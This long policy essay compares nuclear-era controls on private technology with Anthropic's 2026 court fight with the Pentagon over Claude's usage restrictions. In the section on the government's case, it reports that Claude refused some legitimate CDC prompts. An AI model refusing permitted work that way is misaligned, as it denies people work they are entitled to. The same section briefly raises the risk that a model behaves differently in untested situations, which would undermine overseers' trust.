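Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a British patent the following year. In 1936 he assigned the patent to the Admiralty, the British navy ministry, to keep it secret from Germany, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, a Space.com article.

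Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concluded on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Szilard's patent did not describe a bomb and barely described a reactor. It relied partly on particles that nobody had detected, and Szilard did not know which element would sustain the reaction. But the idea became valuable when scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. An editorial note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* records that he wrote to cancel the patent that December and sent a telegram on 26 January 1939 to reinstate it. He had given the patent to a government because he could not keep it secret himself, as a government could.

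After moving to the United States, Szilard was more willing to use what he knew as leverage. In March 1940 Albert Einstein warned the government, on Szilard's behalf, that Szilard would soon publish a method for setting up a chain reaction in uranium unless someone held the paper back. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette calls this "a bit of scientific and political blackmail". Szilard wanted the government to take the research more seriously, so, like Sengier, he was pressing the technology on a reluctant state.

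Officials nevertheless worried that inventors might use patents to control others' use of atomic energy. A report on Wellerstein's research carried by the public radio station WVIA (2008) describes a government plan to secure a patent monopoly on the whole new industry. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime research agency, pursued this plan through its contracts. Picker (2014), a law professor, explains that one of the agency's two standard forms let the contractor seek patents and gave the government a free licence for military purposes, while the other let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would control the rights.

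Szilard had made some of his inventions before he worked for the government, so it had to negotiate for them, and he wanted payment. According to letters to him from Dean, Anderson and other officials of the Atomic Energy Commission, which later took over the project, he settled in 1943 for $15,417.60 after long negotiations, with advice from his own lawyer. The letters do not mention the pressure on him. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US energy department's science information office, says that in October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien". Groves did not send it, because a senior physicist intervened by telegram. Wellerstein, in The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *This Week in Nuclear History*, says that Szilard signed over his rights in the reactor he had designed with Enrico Fermi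 only when Groves threatened to remove him from the project.

The government imposed a hard bargain on someone whose patents gave him no power to stop the project. It could already use any patented invention and leave a court to set the price. Owning the patents also gave it control over everyone else's use of the inventions after the war. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein concludes that patents now look inadequate for controlling such a weapon, but that officials took them seriously when no other law regulated it.

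Joliot's team in Paris had also applied for American patents on a reactor. Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research agency, had the applications made secret in 1942, and an American court rejected them in 1959 because they were too vague for anyone to build a reactor from them. Wellerstein thinks that even if the French had won, they would have received royalties but no say over how Americans used reactors.

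### Contractors and scientists who left

DuPont, the chemical company, came closest to refusing its own government. In the autumn of 1942 Groves asked it to build and run a plant to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. The company hesitated because it knew chemistry rather than nuclear physics, and because critics had called it a merchant of death over its profits from the First World War. Its technical doubts were reasonable. According to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), the contract bound DuPont only to "attempt" a plant that would make about a pound of plutonium a day. By September 1943 the world's supply was about four-millionths of a pound.

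DuPont accepted for a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave up any claim to patents and insisted on leaving the business after the war. The government agreed to bear the unusual risks. DuPont built the plant at Hanford, in Washington state, and handed it over to General Electric in 1946. None of DuPont's conditions restricted what the government could do with the plutonium.

Monsanto, another chemical company, ran a government laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1945 and gave it up in 1947. Union Carbide took over, and the laboratory, renamed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the country's largest supplier of radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry. The government lost some experienced managers when each company left. But the buildings, the uranium and most of the staff stayed, so neither company could have denied the state a bomb by leaving.

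Scientists who refused to join or stay in the Allied bomb project withheld only their own work, which the argument from conscience protects much more strongly than a company's goods. Lise Meitner, who helped to explain fission, refused an invitation to join. Joseph Rotblat joined out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up. Neither had any property or secret method that the project needed and could not get from others.

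A firm that cites these scientists as precedents has to show that its decision is as much a matter of conscience as theirs. It also has to consider that its refusal can withdraw hundreds of trained people at once, including those who would rather have stayed.

### How states closed the question

Governments moved to control uranium before a private owner had refused to sell it. Eldorado, a Canadian company, mined uranium near the Arctic Circle and refined it in Ontario. According to a book extract in *Use of Canadian Uranium*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group CCNR, British officials visited Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, on 15 June 1942. They wanted his government to acquire the property "so as to prevent competition in price". The government quietly bought up shares and in 1944 took over the whole company, with compensation. Eldorado had not refused to sell and was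 already supplying the Americans, but it was a private business with something that several governments wanted.

The American answer came in August 1946, when U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and removed the most dangerous parts of the field from private ownership:

- All fissionable material, meaning chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, became the Commission's property. Researchers could borrow some, but nobody could receive enough to make a bomb.
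- The Commission became the only lawful owner of plants that made this material, apart from research facilities too small to supply a bomb in a reasonable time.
- Companies could go on mining uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground, and the Commission could requisition supplies.
- Nobody could make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority.
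- Inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons could not receive patents. The Act revoked existing ones.

The Act promised "just compensation" to people who lost property or patents under it, but getting it could take years. Turchetti's *Slow Neutrons*, a history of Fermi's slow-neutron patent, describes how a company applied for payment under the Act and how slow the bargaining was.

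The patent rules caused the fiercest argument. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, by Newman and Miller, is an insider's account, since James Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee on atomic energy. Because patents are public, Congress had to choose between protecting inventors' property and keeping secrets. The House of Representatives voted for a version that ignored the need for secrecy, but the Senate's version won. Newman and Miller thought inventors had lost little of practical value, because only the government could lawfully use a weapon patent anyway.

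Congress found a neater solution for dual-use inventions. The owner lost patent rights only to the extent that someone used the invention to make fissionable material or a weapon. Newman and Miller give the example of a high-vacuum pump, which helps to separate uranium but also has uses in other industries. The owner could still enforce the patent against ordinary customers, but could not use it to stop the Commission from licensing another manufacturer to make pumps for its plants. This removed any power the patent gave over the bomb programme and left the civilian business almost unaffected.

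The Act did not oblige any company to work for the Commission. It authorised contracts with private firms to run the government's plants, and Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, notes that this carried into peacetime a system the government had previously used only in national emergencies. General Electric could run Hanford without owning either the plant or the plutonium, and it could leave. (Makers of ordinary goods for the programme were in a weaker position, since the 1948 law on compulsory orders expressly covered the atomic energy programme.)

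Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 after critics complained that it shut out private enterprise and kept useful information from other countries. *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the main changes, which let licensed companies own nuclear facilities, use fissionable material and obtain more patents. The government owned the material and leased it to them until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of it. By then utilities were ordering reactors to make electricity, which looked quite separate from making bombs. The bans on private atomic weapons and on patents useful solely for them remained.

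### Thompson's prediction and Wiblin's reply

Thompson's argument asks what would happen if a technology of this importance grew up in private hands before any such law existed. It has five steps:

1. Nobody can enforce international law, so relations between countries depend in the end on power.
2. A few technologies change how much power a country has. The United States can bomb Iran, but it could not bomb North Korea as freely, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.
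3. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that controls leading AI systems is building a power that could rival the US military.
4. The United States will not tolerate such a power if it claims independence from the government.
5. So the company must leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

In the third step, Thompson borrowed from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Amodei was talking about chip exports, not his company's rights, so Thompson was applying the comparison further than Amodei had. Thompson also granted that the AI models of March 2026 were not powerful enough to rival an army, but he was concerned about where they were heading.

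He agreed with Palmer Luckey that elected leaders should make military decisions, but his own argument was "much more basic and brutal" and did not depend on democracy. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, reports that the journalist Nilay Patel read the piece as a case for fascism. Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations, and complained that Congress was missing from the dispute.

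Wiblin accepts that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave. He objects that Thompson moves from describing this behaviour to saying that people should accept it. A harmful or unlawful act does not become acceptable just because everyone expected it.

Anyone who predicted in January 1940 that Germany would get the heavy water it wanted from Norsk Hydro, by force if necessary, would have been largely right. Hardly anyone now thinks that Aubert should therefore have sold it. If power alone settled whether a firm should sell, the German army in Norway would have had the same claim as an elected American government. An argument from power therefore cannot explain why the elected government deserves more deference.

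Thompson could reply that he was warning Anthropic about what the government may do, and that a sensible company should heed such warnings. Groves's treatment of Szilard shows that officials will threaten someone who holds even a small part of an important technology. But the warning assumes that the government can do whatever it is strong enough to do, and the California ruling against the government's wider measures in the Anthropic dispute shows that the law still affects how far it can go.

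Wiblin's second reply questions the administration's motive. A government that feared private power on a nuclear scale would worry about every leading AI company, not only the one that had refused a contract term. It would ask Congress for new powers, try to stop incompetent firms from building such systems or letting the designs leak to China, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. In Wiblin's view, the administration did none of this and punished one company over a contract.

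The history supports Wiblin on this point. When the American government feared private control of atomic energy, Congress passed a law that applied to everyone and provided compensation, rather than singling out DuPont or Monsanto. This does not refute Thompson's general claim, which Wiblin partly accepts, but it suggests that the claim poorly explains the Pentagon's conduct in 2026. Thompson ended by calling for new laws and stronger oversight, which is a much better conclusion than that the government may destroy the company.

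### Must the firm sell, or should no firm hold it?

Someone who fears a private nuclear power could conclude that the firm must sell its technology to the government on the government's terms, or that no firm should own such technology at all. People who begin with the second conclusion often end up defending the first.

If the danger is that a company could threaten the state, making it sell does not remove that danger. Suppose a firm had built a bomb in 1946 and Congress had merely ordered it to supply the army. The firm would still have had its factory, plutonium, engineers and perhaps some bombs. It could have gone on making more, or sold them abroad unless another law stopped it. Under Thompson's own argument, a company that accepts every military use of its AI would still control the technology, so it would be as much a potential rival to the state as a company that refused.

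Public ownership removes the danger without requiring the firm to help. The 1946 Act put plutonium and weapons under public ownership and let contractors leave. A person can consistently think that no company should be allowed to own a nuclear weapon and that DuPont was free to decline to make plutonium, since the first view is about possession and the second is about work.

A refusal that only deprives the state of a tool also differs from one that gives the firm power to coerce the state. Norsk Hydro could deny Germany heavy water but could not have threatened anyone with it. Most sole suppliers are in the same position. Their refusal may badly harm the government, and compelling them to supply may be justified, but the reasons would be the same as for a vaccine and would not depend on treating the firm as a rival power. Thompson's argument applies only to a firm that could use the technology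 against the state or stop the state from functioning.

A government that claims a private technology has reached this level should be able to satisfy four tests, drawn from what Congress did in 1946. If it fails them, it is probably using the nuclear comparison to win an ordinary contract dispute.

The first test is whether the state can define what it wants to control. In the 1946 Act, Congress could name plutonium and enriched uranium and set limits based on the amount needed for a bomb. This is harder with software or know-how, because copies are easy to make and the same system may write both business letters and attack plans. The second test is whether the rule covers every holder, including firms friendly to the government. Third, the legislature should impose the rule, and the state should pay for any property it takes. The last test is whether the state can separate the dangerous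 part from the civilian uses, as Congress tried to do with vacuum pumps and, after 1954, with power reactors.

Thompson's other views fit badly with a public monopoly. He favours open-source AI, which anyone can download, and argues that the best defence against widespread AI is more AI, an argument no one would make about plutonium. If he is right, the nuclear comparison does not justify strict state control of AI. If the comparison does hold, he should worry much more about open-source release than about one company's contract terms.

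Public ownership also has drawbacks. Companies that wanted to build civilian nuclear power thought the first American monopoly slowed its development. The monopoly also concentrated in one government the power that people feared in private hands.

### A government about to misuse the weapon

Suppose the firm's fear is justified, and its government is about to use a decisive weapon for something indefensible, such as destroying a city to punish its residents. The arguments for making the firm sell then look much weaker. The planned act would be a serious crime, and the postwar trials of industrialists showed that a supplier who knows about such a crime may share the guilt. Refusing would also prevent the crime, because only this firm can make the weapon.

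But a supplier rarely knows this when it has to decide. Governments buy weapons years before they use them, and they usually say, often truthfully, that the purpose is defence. Szilard, for example, pressed the American government to study the bomb because he feared a German one. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he organised a petition by scientists against using it on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. By then he had sold his patent rights and the government owned the bomb. The petition did not change the decision. His letters to the Atomic Energy Commission show that the army later asked him to make his copy of the petition secret again, and that he said he could not because he had already given copies to friends.

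If Szilard had been able to stop the bomb in 1945 by withholding something, one physicist would have decided how the war ended, against the president's view. Many officials believed that a large number of soldiers would have died as a result. The many people who think Szilard was right about Japan can still be uneasy about giving any private person that power, because the next person to hold it may be less scrupulous or wrong.

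Refusing in advance also carries a risk that did not arise with the nerve-gas ingredient. If an enemy is close to getting the same weapon, a government without it may be unable to deter an attack. Allied scientists had good reason to fear this in 1940, although Germany later turned out to have no bomb. A supplier that refused to sell because its own government might one day behave badly could have left that government helpless against Nazi Germany, which was already doing so.

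So a general suspicion of the government is not enough to justify withholding a decisive weapon. The firm needs evidence of a specific and plainly criminal use, and must have no better way to prevent that use. A court may be able to stop the order, and a legislature can refuse the money or hold a hearing. The firm has a much stronger case if the government has stopped answering to either, for instance by cancelling elections or ignoring court rulings, because the government has then lost most of its democratic authority.

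Even a justified refusal would leave the weapon in the company's possession. The company should not keep it or use it as leverage over other matters. It could disable the weapon, or hand control to a lawful authority that the officials planning the crime do not command. Publishing the design would be the worst choice, because it would give every other government the same chance to misuse the weapon. A company that refuses to deliver a weapon but insists on remaining its only owner has become the kind of independent power that Thompson describes, whatever its original reasons.

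Once the state owns the weapon, no company can refuse to deliver it. The 1946 Act relied instead on political controls. Civilians ran the Commission, which could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. But the president could also direct it to hand weapons to the armed forces, so these controls offered little protection against a president who planned to misuse them.

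Individuals and contractors were still free to stop working. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had no visible effect on the project, because nearly all his colleagues stayed. But a government planning an obvious crime would need most of its weapons scientists, plant operators and officers to cooperate, and it could not replace them all quickly. A state that takes decisive weapons out of private ownership therefore has good reason to leave the people who work on them free to quit.

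## Selling with limits on use: the dispute over military AI

A firm that objects to one use of its technology seldom wants to lose the customer altogether. It can sell on the condition that the buyer avoid that use, but the value of the buyer's promise depends on how well the firm can detect and stop a breach. Drug makers that objected to the use of their products in executions had few ways to do this, whereas SpaceX could withhold its Starlink satellite internet service from any area it chose. Anthropic had more control over its AI model, Claude, than the drug makers had over their drugs, but less than SpaceX had over Starlink, which helps explain why two courts reached opposite results in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

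### Execution drugs

In 2010 most American executions began with an injection of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that only one American company, Hospira, still made. Hospira planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted an assurance that the drug would never be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug, which left hospitals as well as prisons without it.

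When states began using pentobarbital, a treatment for severe epilepsy, in executions, its Danish manufacturer Lundbeck restricted sales without cutting off patients. In July 2011 it began selling the drug through a single distributor that turned away prisons in states carrying out executions, and other buyers had to promise not to resell it. More than twenty manufacturers eventually adopted similar controls. After Pfizer did so in May 2016, prisons could no longer openly buy any federally approved drug for an execution.

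Some states got around these controls by buying thiopental from a London wholesaler, until federal agents began seizing the imports. Others paid compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, to make pentobarbital, and legislatures passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. Alabama began using nitrogen gas for executions in 2024, and South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad in 2025.

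Some prisons didn't tell the seller what the drug was for. In 2017 the distributor McKesson said that Arkansas had bought a paralysing drug this way and then kept it after accepting a refund. A judge blocked its use, but the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days. But in 2018 a Nevada judge stopped an execution because the manufacturer, Alvogen, said the state had obtained the company's sedative by deception. A month later a federal judge in Nebraska refused a similar request from Fresenius Kabi, partly because the state's voters had restored the death penalty in a referendum.

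The restrictions delayed many executions without ending them. Annual executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, a period when juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, and by 2025 they were back to roughly the 2010 level. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2015, Justice Samuel Alito complained of a "guerrilla war against the death penalty". He had a point, because private pressure was obstructing a punishment that legislatures had approved. But the companies had only declined to supply the drugs, and the states could still find another method. The states responded with secrecy, substitutes and lawsuits, and largely left the companies' other business alone.

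### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX began sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on them. No other company could offer a comparable service at that scale, so SpaceX was in effect a sole supplier.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through SpaceX's Starlink network, towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk, who controls SpaceX, had ordered the coverage off. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage near Crimea was already off and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also cited American sanctions on Crimea and said he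 would have obeyed an order from the president.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022, which SpaceX denied. That would be quite different from declining to extend coverage, which leaves an army where it was, because troops can be killed when they lose a service they are using.

Even on the milder account, one executive decided whether an attack could go ahead, at a few hours' notice and without having to explain himself to the public. This is much closer to the veto Palmer Luckey fears than anything the drug makers did. Ukraine's government had no legal power over an American company, but the US government did. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which moved at least part of the decision to elected leaders.

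### The July 2025 agreement and the ultimatum

Most of the facts of the Anthropic case come from the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and most were undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the ordinary one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As an example of lethal autonomous warfare, the D.C. Circuit described Claude identifying a target, deciding that it met the criteria for attack and launching the strike.

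With both restrictions in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Officials praised the product and recorded no concern about its security.

The dispute began that autumn, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

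Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

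Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. In private emails he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company.

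OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to staff that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater". If the layer can block a request, OpenAI may have more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had under its contract. If it cannot, Amodei's description may be fair, though he was unlikely to praise a rival's deal.

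Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By then the government had taken four measures, which the courts treated differently from one another.

| Measure | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's announcement | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | California: unlawful for agencies to carry out |
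| Hegseth's ban | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | California: unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excludes Anthropic from the department's national security systems | California: set aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | Excludes Claude from the department's information systems, including contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit: upheld; petition for rehearing filed |

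### The company's case: reliability and the law's gaps

Anthropic defended the two restrictions on different grounds. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Large language models can make mistakes that their developers didn't expect, and the risk grows when a model acts without supervision. In January Amodei told Michael that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and was not second-guessing how the department conducted operations.

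This is the more modest of the two arguments. An aircraft maker that sets a maximum speed is not taking part in foreign policy, and it may raise the limit when it builds a stronger wing. Anthropic likewise based its objection on what "today's technology" could safely do.

But an aircraft maker normally warns the air force and leaves the decision to it. The department has its own testers and, after hearing the warning, could decide that a faulty autonomous weapon was better than none. The best reply is that the people who would die in a mistaken strike, whether civilians or the department's own soldiers, have not accepted the risk. A supplier that expects such deaths has a fair claim to refuse to contribute to them. That claim weakens as the model improves, and if the firm never revised the restriction, it would be hard to believe that preventing those deaths was its reason.

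The argument about surveillance applies even if the model works as intended. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", a gap Dean Ball illustrated with purchases of location data. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have taken the view that they may still buy similar records from data brokers. An agency could have Claude analyse the purchased records and still comply with a contract limited to "all lawful uses".

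Government lawyers are also the first to decide what counts as lawful, and they often do so in secret. The *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic. Former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs for the company.

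A supplier's contract, however, protects privacy much less well than a law would. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a breach only from a leak, a lawsuit or an honest official, much as a drug maker learned from the newspapers that a prison had used its sedative. The clause would mainly restrain officials who respect their contracts. This also undermines the claim that the clause gave Anthropic control over the army.

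### The government's case: a veto and a model that keeps changing

The government's complaint about a veto rested partly on Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If his account is accurate, this was a serious problem, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the telephone. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the restrictions themselves. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to be flexible, but the offer gave the department a good reason to reject the arrangement.

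The second part concerned a real operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the appeal ruling, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. A company should be able to ask how its product is being used, but officials who hear the question in the middle of a military campaign may reasonably wonder what the company will do next.

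Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology that a mission depends on. Thayer also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

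The government also questioned whether it could trust the model, first saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence contradicted this. Once a model is installed on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. SpaceX, by contrast, ran Starlink day to day.

The government then turned to the risk that Anthropic might build something harmful into a later version. An army must eventually replace its model, and the supplier controls the training of each new one. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that it rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice. Still,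 the incident showed that a supplier's judgement can shape a model's behaviour in ways a customer discovers only when something fails.

Testing reduces this risk. The department and its cloud providers test each new version on realistic tasks, and the department decides when to install it. No test can cover every situation, and a model could in principle behave differently in one the testers did not anticipate. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, since all of them are "black boxes" whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on whether officials could trust the company. Anthropic had said openly which uses it opposed. This revealed a motive to interfere, but a company planning sabotage would be foolish to announce its disagreement first.

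### Two statutes and two courts

The government used two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the designation before the D.C. Circuit rested on a different legal authority from the one in California. The statutes' definitions of a supply chain risk look similar, but two differences in wording mattered a great deal. Section 3252, from a defence law for 2011, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

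In California, Judge Rita Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking and hidden code. She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting openly on a contract term. She also found that the department had not followed its own procedures. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He wrote the four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The statute also required the department to consider milder measures, and there was no sign that anyone had done so.

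Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Nobody in the department had recorded a worry about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the announcements attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". The department argued that it would have taken the same measures because of the refusal alone. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department's lawyers had also said that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract's terms. On that reasoning, accepting the clause on 27 February would not have protected Anthropic from the measures. She held that the company had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, but rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

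On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but focused on what the company does to Claude. They saw a risk that it would deny the department functions it needed, since it trains the model to refuse some tasks. The company's lack of a remote switch was not decisive, because the department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber".

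The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic received the department's reasons on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, including "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

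The literal text supports the majority's reading. Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, when an existing law already said "adversary" and "subvert". But if the reading is right, nearly every software supplier poses a supply chain risk, since nearly all of them build limits into their products and could add more. The only remaining protection is the requirement that the secretary find the measure necessary and milder ones unavailable, and a court that accepts a clean break as sufficient reason makes that requirement easy to meet. Henderson's reading avoids this result, but it gives the department less power against a supplier whose well-meant restrictions really would make its product fail in battle.

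The two rulings are largely compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They also focused on different kinds of control. Lin paid most attention to the contract and to whether Anthropic could reach an installed model, while the appeal judges looked mainly at the model's training. Their disagreement about speech is harder to reconcile, because both designations bore the same date and drew on the same memo by Michael, yet one court found that he and Hegseth were punishing criticism and the other that they were responding to a refusal.

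Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It claims that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its petition also argues that the department skipped the notice that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's deliberations shows which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic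 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The petition was still undecided in late November. Morse predicts that the court will grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order had been waiting for the D.C. ruling, so both disputes could continue for years. The section 4713 designation remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

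### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. To distinguish that choice from punishment, she applied a free-speech rule that gives the government more freedom as an employer or customer than when it governs. She held that the measures went far beyond a customer's decision, partly because they served to make a public example of Anthropic and so influence other companies. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient rule for customers.

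More than a hundred business customers soon contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had continued to grow, but that growth came after Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and allowed officials and contractors to keep using Claude.

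Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was plainly a punishment, and the department's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Trump's order was almost as clearly a punishment. A president might have reasons to prefer one supplier across the government, but Anthropic could not have interrupted military operations at the housing finance agency, which had none.

The section 4713 designation is the hard case, because it affects only the department's own systems and the work that contractors do on them. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances against judicial interference in military supply during a war. The department also had a legitimate reason to look beyond its own contracts. Cancelling Anthropic's direct contract would not remove the restrictions from a targeting system that a contractor had built with Claude.

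The department could have dealt with this problem without singling anyone out by requiring every contractor to certify that no component of a combat system came with limits on lawful use. This would have been an ordinary purchasing specification that any supplier could meet by changing its terms, and it would have excluded Claude as effectively as the designation did. Hegseth's January memo already did something similar for direct purchases of AI. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also contrasts the designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

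So the designation mainly added speed and a stigma. Speed might justify it if Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during a campaign, but the company had offered to help the department switch, and the department itself kept the model for up to six months. The stigma makes the measure a penalty because other suppliers can see it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the petition similarly argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon. The department can fairly answer that it used a power Congress gave it, and so far the court Congress chose to review the matter agrees.

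### Limits set by Congress

If federal law prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with AI and required a human decision before a lethal strike, "any lawful use" and Anthropic's terms would permit nearly the same uses. This is why people on both sides have called on Congress to act. A statute would bind OpenAI, xAI and every later supplier, so an agency could not avoid the limits by changing vendors. Courts and inspectors general would interpret the limits, and no commander would need to consult a company. Voters could also change them, which they cannot do with a company's usage policy.

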